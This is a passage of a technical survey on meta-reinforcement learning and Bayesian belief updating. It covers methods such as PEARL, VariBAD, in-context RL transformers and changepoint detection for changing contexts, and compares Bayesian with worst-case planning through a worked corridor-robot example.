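A second design represents the context explicitly, as a short vector. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL, in which an encoder network turns each observed transition into a bell-shaped (Gaussian) estimate of the vector. Multiplying these estimates gives the belief. For example, if two transitions suggest the values 1 and 3 with equal variance, the combined belief centres on 2 with half the variance. The order of the transitions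 doesn't affect the belief, which is right for a fixed context but not for one that changes during use.

PEARL does posterior sampling with a learned belief. It draws one vector from the belief, acts on it for a whole episode, then updates the belief and draws again. Because the vector separates inference from control, the policy can learn from old stored data while the encoder learns from recent data. Rakelly and colleagues report that meta-training needed 20 to 100 times less experience than with earlier methods. But like other posterior sampling methods, PEARL never takes an action solely to gather information.

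*VariBAD* avoids this by giving the policy the belief itself, for example as a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the vector, instead of a single draw. The policy can then act differently when it is uncertain. A recurrent encoder produces the belief q(m | hₜ) about the vector m from the history hₜ up to step t, and a second network, the decoder, predicts states and rewards from m. At each step, the two networks learn by maximising

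E[ log p(τ | m) ] − KL( q(m | hₜ) ‖ q(m | hₜ₋₁) ),

where m is a draw from the current belief and τ is the complete run, including the part after step t. The first term rewards vectors that predict the run well. Predicting the future as well as the past pushes the encoder to represent how the environment works, since a plain record of the history would not say what happens in states the agent has yet to visit. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, so the second term charges for every change of belief. The encoder should revise its belief only if the revision improves the predictions enough. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the run, known as a variational bound, and maximising it avoids the intractable sum over all contexts.

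The decoder is not used after training. From the third episode on, this agent performed as well in the small hidden-goal grid as an agent that was given the goal's position. The exact Bayes-optimal agent reached that level one episode earlier.

### Transformers trained on decision histories

The third design drops the explicit memory. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, takes the whole history as input and outputs the next action. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, where "context" means the input history, not the hidden quantity the network has to infer from it.

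*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) trains a transformer on records of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learning many separate tasks. The transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it in the record, including earlier episodes. Because the actions get better over each record, the transformer has to reproduce the improvement to predict them accurately. The trained transformer improved on new tasks without weight updates, and with less data than the algorithm it had imitated.

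The decision-pretrained transformer instead learns from examples labeled with the best action. For each example, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023, *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*) sample an environment, a record of interactions with it, a state, and the best action in that state. The network receives the record and the state, and its loss is the negative log of the probability it assigns to the best action.

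By the same reasoning as for prediction, the loss is lowest when the network gives each action the probability that it is the best, given the record. Drawing an action from these probabilities has the same effect as drawing a context from the belief and taking the best action for that context, so the ideal network is a posterior sampler.

Lee and colleagues trained a network on five-armed bandits and found that it explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms, although it had never practised exploring. When the arms' rewards followed a hidden linear pattern, the network explored as efficiently as an algorithm built for such patterns, even though its training data came from an algorithm that ignored them. A designer does not have to specify the structure of the environments if the training distribution contains it. However, the method requires knowing or computing the best action in every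 training environment. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) covers this method as one case of a more general framework and calls the training distribution "the environment prior".

What a network would learn under perfect training depends on the signal it trains on:

| Method | What carries the context | Training signal | Result of perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | recurrent memory | total reward over a trial | Bayes-optimal policy |
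| PEARL | one vector drawn from a learned belief | reward | posterior sampling |
| VariBAD | the learned belief itself | reward, and prediction of states and rewards | Bayes-optimal policy, if the vector captures the context |
| Algorithm distillation | the full history | actions of a learning algorithm | that algorithm's behaviour, averaged over the belief |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | the full history | best action in each environment | posterior sampling |

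### Current practice

Recent work mostly uses transformers and trains them either on recorded decisions or directly on reward. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, report that training on reward with long histories is unstable and that researchers have had to modify the standard algorithms, for instance by using several discount factors at once. Researchers also still use supervised training. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, keep the objective of the decision-pretrained transformer but replace the rewards in its input with comparisons of which action or run was better. They assume that test tasks come from the training distribution.

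*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces the development from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large agent with memory that trains on a very wide range of tasks. Its automated curriculum picks tasks slightly beyond the agent's current ability. This speeds up learning but also changes how often each task appears, and therefore the prior. Ortega and colleagues point out that a trainer can change these frequencies on purpose. Drawing an environment more often when the policy does badly in it makes the policy more cautious and moves meta-training towards planning for the worst case.

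### Comparing trained networks with exact solutions

Researchers can cleanly test how close trained networks come to the ideal only on tasks where they can compute the exact solution. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained ten recurrent networks on each of 14 such tasks, ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, with episodes of 20 steps. The networks' predictions were almost identical to the exact ones, and in the bandits they earned almost the same reward as the exact solution. Different training runs took different paths at first but ended at the same behaviour.

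They also compared the agents' memory states by training another network to translate one agent's state into the other's. Translating from the trained network to the exact agent worked well, so the trained network's memory contains the belief. The reverse often failed. The exact agent's state depends only on the counts, so it is the same after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, whereas the trained network's states may differ. But a good match between memory states is weak evidence on its own. Even untrained networks showed one in the bandit tasks, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state.

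Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. In the bandit tasks, they compared only rewards because several policies can be equally good, but two agents can earn the same reward while holding different beliefs.

### Two tests that any posterior sampler must pass

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, looked for differences that don't show up in rewards. They trained decision-pretrained transformers on three kinds of bandit and tested them for two properties that follow from Bayes' rule.

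The first is that the belief depends on the history only through a few totals. In a bandit with independent arms, these are the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm. Chen, Du and colleagues rearranged histories so that the rewards ran from lowest to highest, or replaced each arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same average. Neither change alters the totals, so neither should affect the choice of action. In bandits where every reward is 0 or 1, they only reordered the rewards. Each test covered 5,000 environments, and every change shifted the action probabilities systematically, with a largest p-value of 0.0002 for the standard transformer.

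The second property, which underlies the value of information, is that the possible new beliefs average out to the old one. In the corridor, a failure (probability 0.23) raises the belief in ice from 0.05 to 0.17, and a success (probability 0.77) lowers it to 0.013. Weighted by their probabilities, these new beliefs average to 0.05. Testing this property requires a network that can generate future rewards, so Chen, Du and colleagues built two variants that predict rewards as well as actions. They let each variant continue a history on its own and checked whether its action probabilities stayed the same on average. DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT failed all but two, which had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

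Yet in bandits with Gaussian rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's. Sensitivity to input order was not the main cause of the failures. When the researchers rebuilt the network so that input order could not affect its output, it passed the sorting test automatically but still failed the others.

With 5,000 samples, even a tiny consistent shift gives a very small p-value, so the p-values are a poor guide to the size of the errors. Histories in which rewards rise steadily almost never occur in training, so the loss barely constrains how the network handles them. The DPT′ result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because this variant predicts the reward of the action it considers best. An arm's reward is higher on average given that it is the best arm than given the history alone, so feeding such rewards back in would push even an exact belief towards the chosen arm.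 GDPT's failures are stronger evidence because it predicts the next action and reward as they would actually occur.

Good performance does not show that a network does exact inference. The regret bound for posterior sampling applies to an exact sampler, and it may not hold for a transformer that resembles one on typical histories. The tests cover only bandits, and only networks that learn from recorded decisions.

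### A corpus with a known prior

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, could measure the errors directly, because they wrote the whole training corpus themselves. In their text puzzles, an agent has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest, with a key and a hammer at hand. Normally the key works 80 percent of the time and the hammer never does. With probability ν the rule has changed, in which case the key never works and the hammer always does. After k failures with the key, the belief that the rule has changed is

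π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2ᵏ).

For ν = 0.05 this gives 21 percent after one failure, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. If only one attempt is left, the key works with probability 0.8 · (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is the better choice when π exceeds 0.8/1.8, about 0.44. The best player tries the key twice and then uses the hammer.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million generated games by a player that switches with probability π(k), which amounts to posterior sampling. The models reproduced the player's hedging almost exactly, giving the hammer a probability of 22 percent after one failure and 56 percent after two, compared with 21 and 57 percent from the formula. They correctly gave it a higher probability under rules that changed more often. They were less accurate on rules that appeared in only 900 games, and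 responded too weakly to each failure.

The models were then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for solving the puzzle. The share on the hammer fell to 10 percent after one failure and rose to 77 percent after two. The models now matched the belief less accurately but came closer to the best decision, and the training closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the original models and the optimal policy. Both shifts fit the theory, since imitating a posterior sampler should produce a posterior sampler and training on reward should produce a policy that commits to the better option.

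The second stage failed when the corpus rarely showed the right move. In some corpora, the researchers replaced most games with those of a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When a switch after two failures appeared in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs learned it if the algorithm compared attempts in small groups. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training even reduced the small probability that the models had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

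The algorithm compares several attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If no attempt in a group switches and wins, the network learns nothing about switching from that group, while groups in which the key happens to work keep reinforcing its use. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine test rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some of them.

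The rule changed in 5 percent of puzzles throughout these experiments, so the changed environments were well within the prior's support. A trained agent can still handle them badly if its training seldom produces the right behaviour there, but an exact planner with the same prior would not fail in this way.

A larger budget helped. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the original model to calculate how many groups should contain a winning switch over a whole run, and found that a run had even odds of success when this number was about 35. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, and the calculation had predicted 15.1. By the same calculation, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for even odds. The figure of 35 is specific to these puzzles and this algorithm, and the largest model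 had only 85 million parameters.

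## What must be added when the context changes during use?

The methods described so far infer a context that stays the same while the agent acts. Old observations therefore count as much as new ones, and a long run of consistent evidence makes the belief almost certain. If the context then changes, the agent needs an equally long run of contrary evidence to offset the earlier evidence.

The robot that chooses between the corridor and the detour shows how long this can take. Its prior probability for ice is 0.05, and if it compares only the next rewards, it leaves the corridor when the odds of ice exceed 5. Suppose its first 20 attempts succeed. Each success divides the odds by 4, so they fall from 1 in 19 to about 1 in 21 trillion. If the floor now freezes, the robot needs 24 more failures than successes from then on before it takes the detour. Twenty of these cancel the earlier successes,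 and the other 4 are what it would have needed at the start. The robot still gets through on ice one time in five, so it makes 40 attempts on average before it switches.

The longer the floor stays dry, the longer the robot takes to switch to the detour after ice forms. After 1,000 crossings of a dry floor, it has about 600 more successes than failures, so it will keep crossing the ice roughly 1,000 more times. Once it takes the detour, it never comes back, even if the floor dries the next day.

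### Predicting the context before updating the belief

The remedy is one extra line of arithmetic. Let K(c′ | c) be the probability that context c′ follows context c at the next step. The agent first predicts the context and then updates on what it observes:

b̄(c′) = Σ b(c) · K(c′ | c), summed over c,

b′(c) = b̄(c) · P_c(s′ | s, a) · R_c(r | s, a) / Z.

The second line is the rule for a fixed context with b̄ in place of b. If contexts never change, the first line gives b̄ = b.

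Suppose the floor switches from dry to icy, or back, with probability h at each step, called the switching rate. For the belief in ice, the first line becomes b̄ = h + (1 − 2h) · b. With h = 0.01, this moves every belief 2 percent of the way towards one half, which barely changes an uncertain belief but strongly limits how extreme a belief can become. However many successes the robot has seen, it starts the next attempt with a belief in ice of at least 0.013. From that minimum, five failures raise the belief to 0.06, 0.21, 0.51, 0.80 and 0.93. The last value is past the limit of 5/6, so the robot leaves after five failures instead of 24.

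The robot gets no evidence on the detour, but the prediction step keeps moving its belief back towards one half. After 13 steps the belief is just below 5/6, and the robot tries the corridor again. If that attempt fails, it waits another 15 steps.

| Assumed switching rate per step | Failures in a row before leaving, after 20 successes | Steps on the detour before the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
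| 0 | 24 | never tries again |
| 0.1% | 6 | 54 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 |
| 10% | 4 | 1 |

The assumed rate of change has little effect on how quickly the robot notices that the floor has frozen. Each failure multiplies the odds that it has frozen by 4, so a rate 100 times higher saves only two failures. The rate matters much more for deciding when to return, because on the detour the robot has only the assumed rate to go on.

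A robot that allows for change loses some reward when nothing changes. On a floor that stays dry, an unlucky run of failures makes the 1 percent robot leave the corridor about once in 1,200 crossings, and it then gets a reward of 0.3 instead of 0.8 for at least 13 steps. On a floor that stays icy, it keeps testing a corridor that is worse than the detour. In both cases it loses about 0.01 reward per crossing or less. Testing loses so little only because a failed attempt does no damage, and a robot that might fall through the ice would lose more.

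A planner that accounted for the value of information would test even more often, since one success can restore many good crossings. If the agent can act only on the most recent evidence, the choice of test matters too. *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (Jin, Hung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions and four hidden states. In two of the states, the first action has the same average reward of 0.4, but the second action is better than the first in one state and worse in the other. Repeating the first action therefore can't distinguish these two states, but trying both actions in quick succession can. The paper's algorithms repeat such probes when predictions go wrong, when two actions look almost equally good, or when the last probe is old, and they never estimate K. The probes fail when rewards are noisy, when states give similar rewards, or when the state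 changes during a probe.

### Switching among a list of modes

The corridor with a switching rate is a small hidden-mode MDP, a model that Choi, Yeung and Zhang introduced in 1999 in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. The model has a small number of modes, each an ordinary MDP, and exactly one is active at any time. The active mode changes according to a Markov chain, so the next mode depends only on the current one. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies the same structure, with modes that the agent cannot observe or measure.

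In a Markov chain, the chance of leaving a mode does not depend on how long the mode has lasted. A floor that has been icy for a minute is as likely to thaw at the next step as one that has been icy for a month. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a semi-Markov variant that drops this assumption by drawing a duration at random whenever a mode begins. The survey also notes the main limitation of the original model, that the designer has to fix the number of modes at the start.

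The designer rarely knows the switching probabilities either, and having to estimate them weakens the regret guarantee. In *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics*, Li and Stoltz (2026) study an agent that sees features such as economic indicators, while a hidden state such as "crisis" or "growth" drives both the features and the rewards. The agent knows the number of hidden states but not the probabilities of switching between them. In a simplified version, where rewards depend on the hidden state only through the belief, they prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4). If the agent knew the correct belief, the bound would be about √T. When rewards depend on the hidden state itself, their bound is T^(7/8).

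Small differences between these exponents greatly change how quickly the guaranteed average loss per round falls. Halving it takes 4 times as many rounds under the √T bound, 16 times as many under T^(3/4) and 256 times as many under T^(7/8). These bounds are upper limits, so a better algorithm or a sharper proof could still improve on them.

### A context that moves between episodes

Some contexts take a new value each time, close to the last one or related to it in some regular way, rather than jumping between a few modes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) defines the dynamic-parameter MDP for this case. It is a hidden-parameter MDP in which the continuous parameter vector stays fixed within an episode, and the next episode's vector depends on the current one instead of being drawn afresh.

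The LILAC algorithm learns how the context changes between episodes. After each episode, an encoder network turns that episode's data into an estimate of the context. A recurrent network uses the sequence of past estimates to predict the next one, and the policy acts on this prediction throughout the next episode. Training resembles VariBAD's, except that the penalty is for deviating from the recurrent network's prediction instead of from the previous belief. The agent therefore starts each episode from a forecast instead of the fixed prior used by agents that treat episodes as unrelated.

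Xie and colleagues tested LILAC on a simulated robot arm reaching for a target it cannot see, a running robot with changing winds and target speeds, a four-legged robot with a changing load, and an open world without resets. LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than three standard algorithms in all four tasks. One of these algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC), mixes experience from all episodes and settled on an average behaviour. In the arm task, the target moved along a circle by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 radians per episode, and LILAC did about equally well at each speed. When the target stayed fixed, LILAC matched SAC.

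The circle makes this a favourable test, because the target moves by the same angle every time and a network can learn to predict it almost exactly. LILAC has no such advantage when the context jumps at random. It also doesn't revise its forecast during an episode, and Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between the moving and the fixed target to imprecise forecasts. They list as a limitation the assumption that the context never changes within an episode, which may be unrealistic.

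### Inferring how long ago the context changed

If the possible contexts can't be listed and change without a pattern, an agent can instead ask how much of its history is still relevant. Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) does this by inferring the run length, the number of steps since the last change. The agent keeps a probability for each run length, and for each one a separate belief based only on the observations since that change. At every step:

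1. Each run length predicts the next observation from its own belief, and its probability is multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened.
2. A share H of the result moves to run length zero, because a change may have just occurred, and the rest moves to a run length one step longer.
3. The agent rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

H is called the hazard and can depend on the run length, for instance if a change becomes more likely as time passes since the last one. A constant hazard is a switching rate. The number of run lengths grows by one per step, and memory use grows with it, so Adams and MacKay drop run lengths whose probability has become small. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses the same recursion in bandits whose rewards change.

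This model assumes that each new context is drawn from the prior, independently of the old one. Suppose the corridor floor is redrawn with probability 0.01 at every step, and each redraw has a 5 percent chance of being icy. After 20 successes, a robot with this model needs seven failures before it leaves the corridor, and it tries the corridor again after 11 steps on the detour. The hazard is still 1 percent, but most redraws leave a dry floor dry, so the robot's belief that the floor is icy rises more slowly than before.

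*An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) builds run lengths into a trained network called SeCBAD. An encoder uses only the steps since a supposed change to produce a belief about the context vector. A decoder's predictions supply the probabilities in step 1. To save computation, the policy receives the belief for the most likely run length instead of the full mixture. On a simulated task of controlling bandwidth in video calls, SeCBAD came close to an agent that was given the true network conditions. During training, SeCBAD also received noisy readings of the true context, which a simulator can provide.

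In one experiment, a four-legged robot had to run in a direction that changed without warning. Assuming a constant hazard of 1/80 worked about as well as using a more accurate hazard estimated from simulations, because each step gave such strong evidence about the direction that the observations outweighed the prior. Similarly, in the corridor, the number of failures before leaving hardly depended on the switching rate. These results don't show that a wrong hazard is harmless in situations like the detour, where the agent sees nothing.

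A detector can also work without any prior over contexts. *DARLING* (2026) runs an algorithm designed for a stationary environment, monitors the recorded rewards and transitions for a change, and restarts the algorithm when the detector raises an alarm. Because the policy may avoid the actions that would reveal a change, DARLING forces extra probing at regular intervals. Its analysis bounds false alarms and late detections, the two errors that the corridor robot trades against each other through its switching rate.

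### Forgetting by windows and discounts

The simplest approach is to forget old evidence at a fixed pace. A sliding window keeps the last w observations, and a discount multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a number slightly below one at each step. Neither method needs a model of change, but both assume that evidence loses value with age, whether or not anything has changed.

With a window of ten steps, the robot leaves the corridor after seven failures, when the window also holds three successes. The first three steps of the detour push those successes out of the window, so the belief in ice rises although the robot has learned nothing. The failures then start to drop out, and the robot tries the corridor again after seven steps. A window also discards good evidence during long stable periods, which hurts most when each observation is noisy and the agent needs many of them.

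| Model | Assumption about change | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-mode MDP | jumps between listed modes; the next depends only on the present one | the number of modes |
| Semi-Markov version | the same, but each mode lasts for a duration drawn when it starts | the number of modes, the form of the durations |
| Dynamic-parameter MDP | moves between episodes by a rule that depends on its last value | training experience that shows the rule |
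| Run-length model | abrupt changes; the new context is unrelated to the old | the hazard and a prior over contexts |
| Window or discount | evidence ages at a steady pace | the window length or discount |

In all five, the context changes regardless of what the agent does. Reactive drift, where the agent's actions change the context, requires a different model.

### Training networks on contexts that change

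VariBAD trains its encoder to predict the whole episode from one context vector. Chen, Zhu and colleagues observe that when an episode has n contexts, only about 1 in n of the transitions it must predict come from the current context. The encoder then tends to learn an average of all the contexts. In their experiments, VariBAD's reward per step fell as the number of changes per episode rose, while SeCBAD's hardly changed.

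*DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) keeps VariBAD's design but trains it on environments in which the context switches at hidden times and the new context may depend on the old one. It makes three changes. The decoder predicts only the transitions that share the current context. The encoder conditions on its belief from before the last switch, which lets it learn how contexts follow one another. A penalty discourages the belief from moving away from the value it will have at the end of the current context, because new evidence about a fixed context should on average bring the belief closer to the truth.

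In a small grid with two possible goals that take turns, VariBAD got stuck at the first goal after the switch. Its average return was 31.8, against 42.9 for the new method. On a simulated arm that must follow a moving goal, where 0 is the best possible score, VariBAD scored −102.4 and the new method −8.4. Modelling how contexts follow one another contributed most to the improvement. In a version of the arm task with recorded training data, the full method scored −15.5. Without that part it scored −95.0, only slightly better than an existing method's −102.0.

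Liang and colleagues also varied the switching rate on a running robot from 0 to 1. At 0, the new method performed slightly better than VariBAD. As switches became more frequent, VariBAD's performance dropped sharply, while the new method's dropped much less. At 1, with a new context at every step, the two performed about the same. At that rate, the last observation gives little information about the present context unless contexts follow a predictable order.

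Meta-training on changing contexts still requires K. The training distribution now determines which contexts exist, how often they change, and in what order, and the network learns all of this from the same samples.

### A filter for motors that reverse

*BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) shows how well the predict-then-update rule can work when the designer knows a great deal about the contexts. It considers a simulated running robot with six motors, some of which reverse direction without warning. The designer knows all four possible patterns of reversal, so one policy, trained for a single reference pattern, can control the robot under any of them, provided the agent knows which motors to reverse.

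The agent finds out by watching its own movements. A group of five networks estimates, from the robot's state before and after each step, what signals the motors must have received. Each pattern implies different signals for the command the agent sent, so the agent can score how well each pattern z fits. Its belief over the M patterns then follows

b̄(z) = (1 − h) · b(z) + h · (1 − b(z)) / (M − 1),

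b′(z) ∝ b̄(z)^δ · exp(ℓ(z)),

where ℓ(z) is the score, h = 0.002 is the switching rate and δ = 0.98 is a discount on older evidence. The agent acts on the most likely pattern.

Over ten training runs, BAPR earned an average return of 3,297 when the pattern changed every 250 steps, compared with 2,287 for soft actor-critic trained for the same number of steps. The reference policy earned 3,422 when given the true pattern and 340 with no correction. The filter identified the right pattern 98.55 percent of the time and took a median of three steps to notice a change. It did this while assuming a constant chance of change at each step, set to half the true average rate, although the changes came on a fixed schedule. The evidence per step must therefore have been strong.

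Zhang and colleagues report two limits of the comparison. BAPR's estimator needed extra training data with the true patterns labelled. BAPR also failed a stricter test that they had registered in advance. It had to beat soft actor-critic in at least eight of the ten runs, and it did so in seven.

The second task, a simulated two-joint arm, isolates the effect of the filter. By accumulating evidence over time, the filter raised the share of correctly identified patterns to 81 percent, from 51 percent when using only the latest step. The return did not improve (−6.76 with the filter and −6.47 without, a difference within the noise). Part of the reason may be that some errors matter little, such as getting the sign of a motor wrong while its command is near zero.

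The method also depends on knowing the four patterns. Zhang and colleagues say that they did not test unknown masses, friction, terrain or irreversible faults, and that arbitrary changes in the dynamics would need a different mechanism.

### History that has become misleading

A transformer that adapts from its input history uses that history as its memory. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) calls a past reward or demonstration valid if taking it into account improves the present decision. In a fixed environment, a longer history usually gives the agent more evidence. After a change, the same history can mislead the agent, though it can become useful again if the old context returns. Age alone is therefore a poor guide to validity, which is a weakness of any fixed window. Past success is also a poor guide, because a record of high rewards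 can lead the agent to the wrong action once the rewards have changed.

Reusing old records can bias an estimate. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (2026) studies how to estimate an average that jumps among a few values and later returns to earlier ones. A learner that recognises a return can pool its old data with the new. But if it misses a short interlude at another value, it adds the interlude's observations to the wrong pool, which biases the estimate when the old value comes back. In the corridor, a frost lasting three crossings would cause this error, since the robot needs five failures to notice ice.

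Trained networks must learn to discount outdated history, and ordinary training may never teach them to. Run and Ding note that a network trained only on fixed environments has had no examples of evidence becoming invalid, so if it fails after the environment changes, the cause may be its training rather than its capacity.

Average return, the usual test, can hide the problem. Suppose the corridor floor is dry for 900 crossings and then icy for 100. The robot that assumes a fixed floor stays in the corridor throughout and earns an average of 0.74 per crossing. The robot with a 1 percent switching rate also earns about 0.74, because it loses nearly as much to false alarms during the dry period as it gains on the ice. But over the 100 icy crossings, the first robot averages 0.20 and the second about 0.28, and only the second would detect the ice if it lasted. Run and Ding recommend reporting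 how long an agent takes to recover after a change, how much worse it does when its history contains outdated evidence, and its dynamic regret, which is the reward it loses relative to an agent that always takes the best action for the current context.

### A second prior

The designer or the training distribution supplies K, just as it supplies the prior over contexts, and the agent reasons from both. But with any switching rate between 0 and 1, the support includes every sequence of dry and icy floors, even those the designer never thought of, whereas a fixed context allows only two, always dry and always icy. The recursion handles all of these sequences with almost no extra computation.

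But K can be wrong in ways that the prior over contexts cannot, such as having the wrong rate. A robot that assumes a rate of 0.1 percent when the true rate is 1 percent notices ice only one failure later than it would with the correct rate, but then stays on the detour for 54 steps. By the end of those steps, there is a one in three chance that the floor is dry again, in which case the robot is giving up 0.5 on every step.

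A model of context changes can have the right average rate but the wrong distribution of durations. Suppose the floor is icy for exactly 100 crossings, then dry for exactly 100, repeatedly. A memoryless model with a change rate of 1 percent has the correct average duration, but a robot that uses it starts testing the floor after 13 steps on the detour and tests again about every 15 steps, although no test can reveal a dry floor before the hundredth crossing. A robot using a semi-Markov model with the right durations would wait and go back on time. LILAC has the opposite weakness, since it learns regular changes in the context and cannot forecast random jumps.

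K only allows switches between contexts on the list. Suppose a leak leaves the corridor passable half the time, so that it matches neither the dry nor the icy context. The corridor is still better than the detour, 0.5 against 0.3, but successes and failures are now equally likely, so the robot's belief wanders until it crosses the limit. The robot with a 1 percent switching rate leaves, comes back to test, and leaves again, because each time it interprets the evidence as another switch between the two floors it knows. The robot that assumes a fixed floor would eventually leave for good.

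## Does planning with a belief cover more environments than planning for the worst case?

The robot in the leaking corridor kept switching between two wrong explanations because its list of possible contexts did not include a half-passable floor. Planning for the worst floor on that list would have left out the same floor. Planning with a belief and planning for the worst case still lead to very different behaviour on the contexts that both include, and the difference affects how many contexts a designer can practically include.

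### One set, two objectives

Let V(π, c) again be the expected return of policy π in context c. Worst-case planning maximises the minimum of V(π, c) over an uncertainty set U, while planning with a belief b maximises Σ b(c) · V(π, c).

Suppose U is the support of b. An average is never lower than the smallest number in it, so every policy's value under the second objective is at least as high as under the first. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to show that the Bayesian objective is the less pessimistic of the two.

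Suppose the corridor floor never changes and γ = 0.95. A robot that plans for the worse of a dry and an icy floor takes the detour on every crossing. It earns a discounted return of 6 on either floor, and no policy can earn more than 6 on ice. The Bayes-optimal robot with a 5 percent prior for ice leaves the corridor only when failures outnumber successes by five. It earns 15.99 on a dry floor and 5.33 on ice, which averages 15.46 under its prior. It gives up some return on ice for a higher return on a dry floor because its prior makes ice unlikely.

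Adding a context to an uncertainty set can also reduce reward much more than adding it to a prior. A robot that was sure of a dry floor would earn 16 there. Adding ice to the uncertainty set lowers this to 6, however unlikely ice is, while adding ice to the prior with probability 0.05 lowers it only to 15.99. A designer who plans with a belief can therefore include many unlikely contexts and lose little reward, whereas a single one in an uncertainty set can make the policy cautious everywhere. However, planning with a belief protects less against unlikely contexts. With a one-in-a-million prior for ice, the robot would wait for 13 net failures and earn 4.69 on an icy floor.

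The inequality compares the objectives on the same set, so it gives no reason to think that a prior's support is larger than an uncertainty set. Either can be larger. An uncertainty set containing every success rate from 0.2 to 0.8 includes the leaking corridor, but a prior over two floors does not. A uniform prior over all success rates from 0 to 1 also includes the corridor, and covers a wider range than that uncertainty set.

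### Gaps in experience as a hidden context

In most applications the agent has no list of floors, only a limited record of experience that is consistent with many environments. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, treat the choice among these environments as a hidden context. They start from a prior over MDPs and update it on the training data. At the start of each test episode, one MDP is drawn from the updated belief and stays fixed, and the agent sees only its states. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance.

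An epistemic POMDP is a Bayes-adaptive MDP in which only a single test episode counts, so lengthy exploration is less useful. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the true environment is drawn from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in the epistemic POMDP. The optimal policy for the epistemic POMDP therefore also has the highest expected return at test time.

That policy can look wrong in every environment the agent has trained in. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can peek through the windows, which works 95 percent of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo, peeking is better unless the robot reads unfamiliar maps correctly more than 95 percent of the time.

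The second example is a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and names its type until it is right, losing 1 for each wrong guess. Standard training produces an agent that repeats the same guess forever. Suppose the agent gives one label probability 0.9 and another 0.1. The Bayes-optimal agent tries the likelier label and then the other, making 0.1 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, and averages 0.6 wrong guesses. An agent that keeps guessing the likelier label has a 0.1 chance of never finishing.

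Ghosh and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, LEEP, which trains four policies on different resamples of the training levels and penalises them for differing from a combined policy. They tested it on four video games with program-generated levels, using 200 levels for training. On new levels, LEEP beat a standard algorithm in three games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm ended up worse than its random starting policy, but LEEP did not. LEEP's policies have no memory, so the gains came from sensible hedging, not from adapting during the episode.

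### An arm that nobody has tried

The contrast with worst-case planning is sharpest in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record and cannot collect more data during training. Most methods are cautious, penalising actions that the record does not cover or planning for the worst environment that fits the record.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-armed bandit. The first arm pays 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, and the recorded data contains only pulls of this arm. They train a group of networks to predict the rewards. The networks' predictions are close for the first arm and disagree roughly ten times as much for the second. The cautious agent subtracts a multiple of this disagreement from the predicted reward, so with a large enough penalty it always pulls the first arm, whatever the second one pays. The Bayesian agent, which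 has no penalty, tries the second arm and then keeps to whichever arm seems better.

If the second arm is worse, the Bayesian agent earns slightly less than the cautious one, and if it is better, the Bayesian agent earns much more. A simplified example shows why. Suppose an agent has 100 pulls, tries the second arm ten times and then commits to the better-looking arm. If the second arm never pays, this agent earns 45 and the cautious agent earns 50. If the second arm pays 90 percent of the time, this agent earns about 90 while the cautious agent still earns 50. Averaged over all payout rates from 0 to 1, this rule earns 60.2, compared with 62.5 for an agent that knew the rate in advance.

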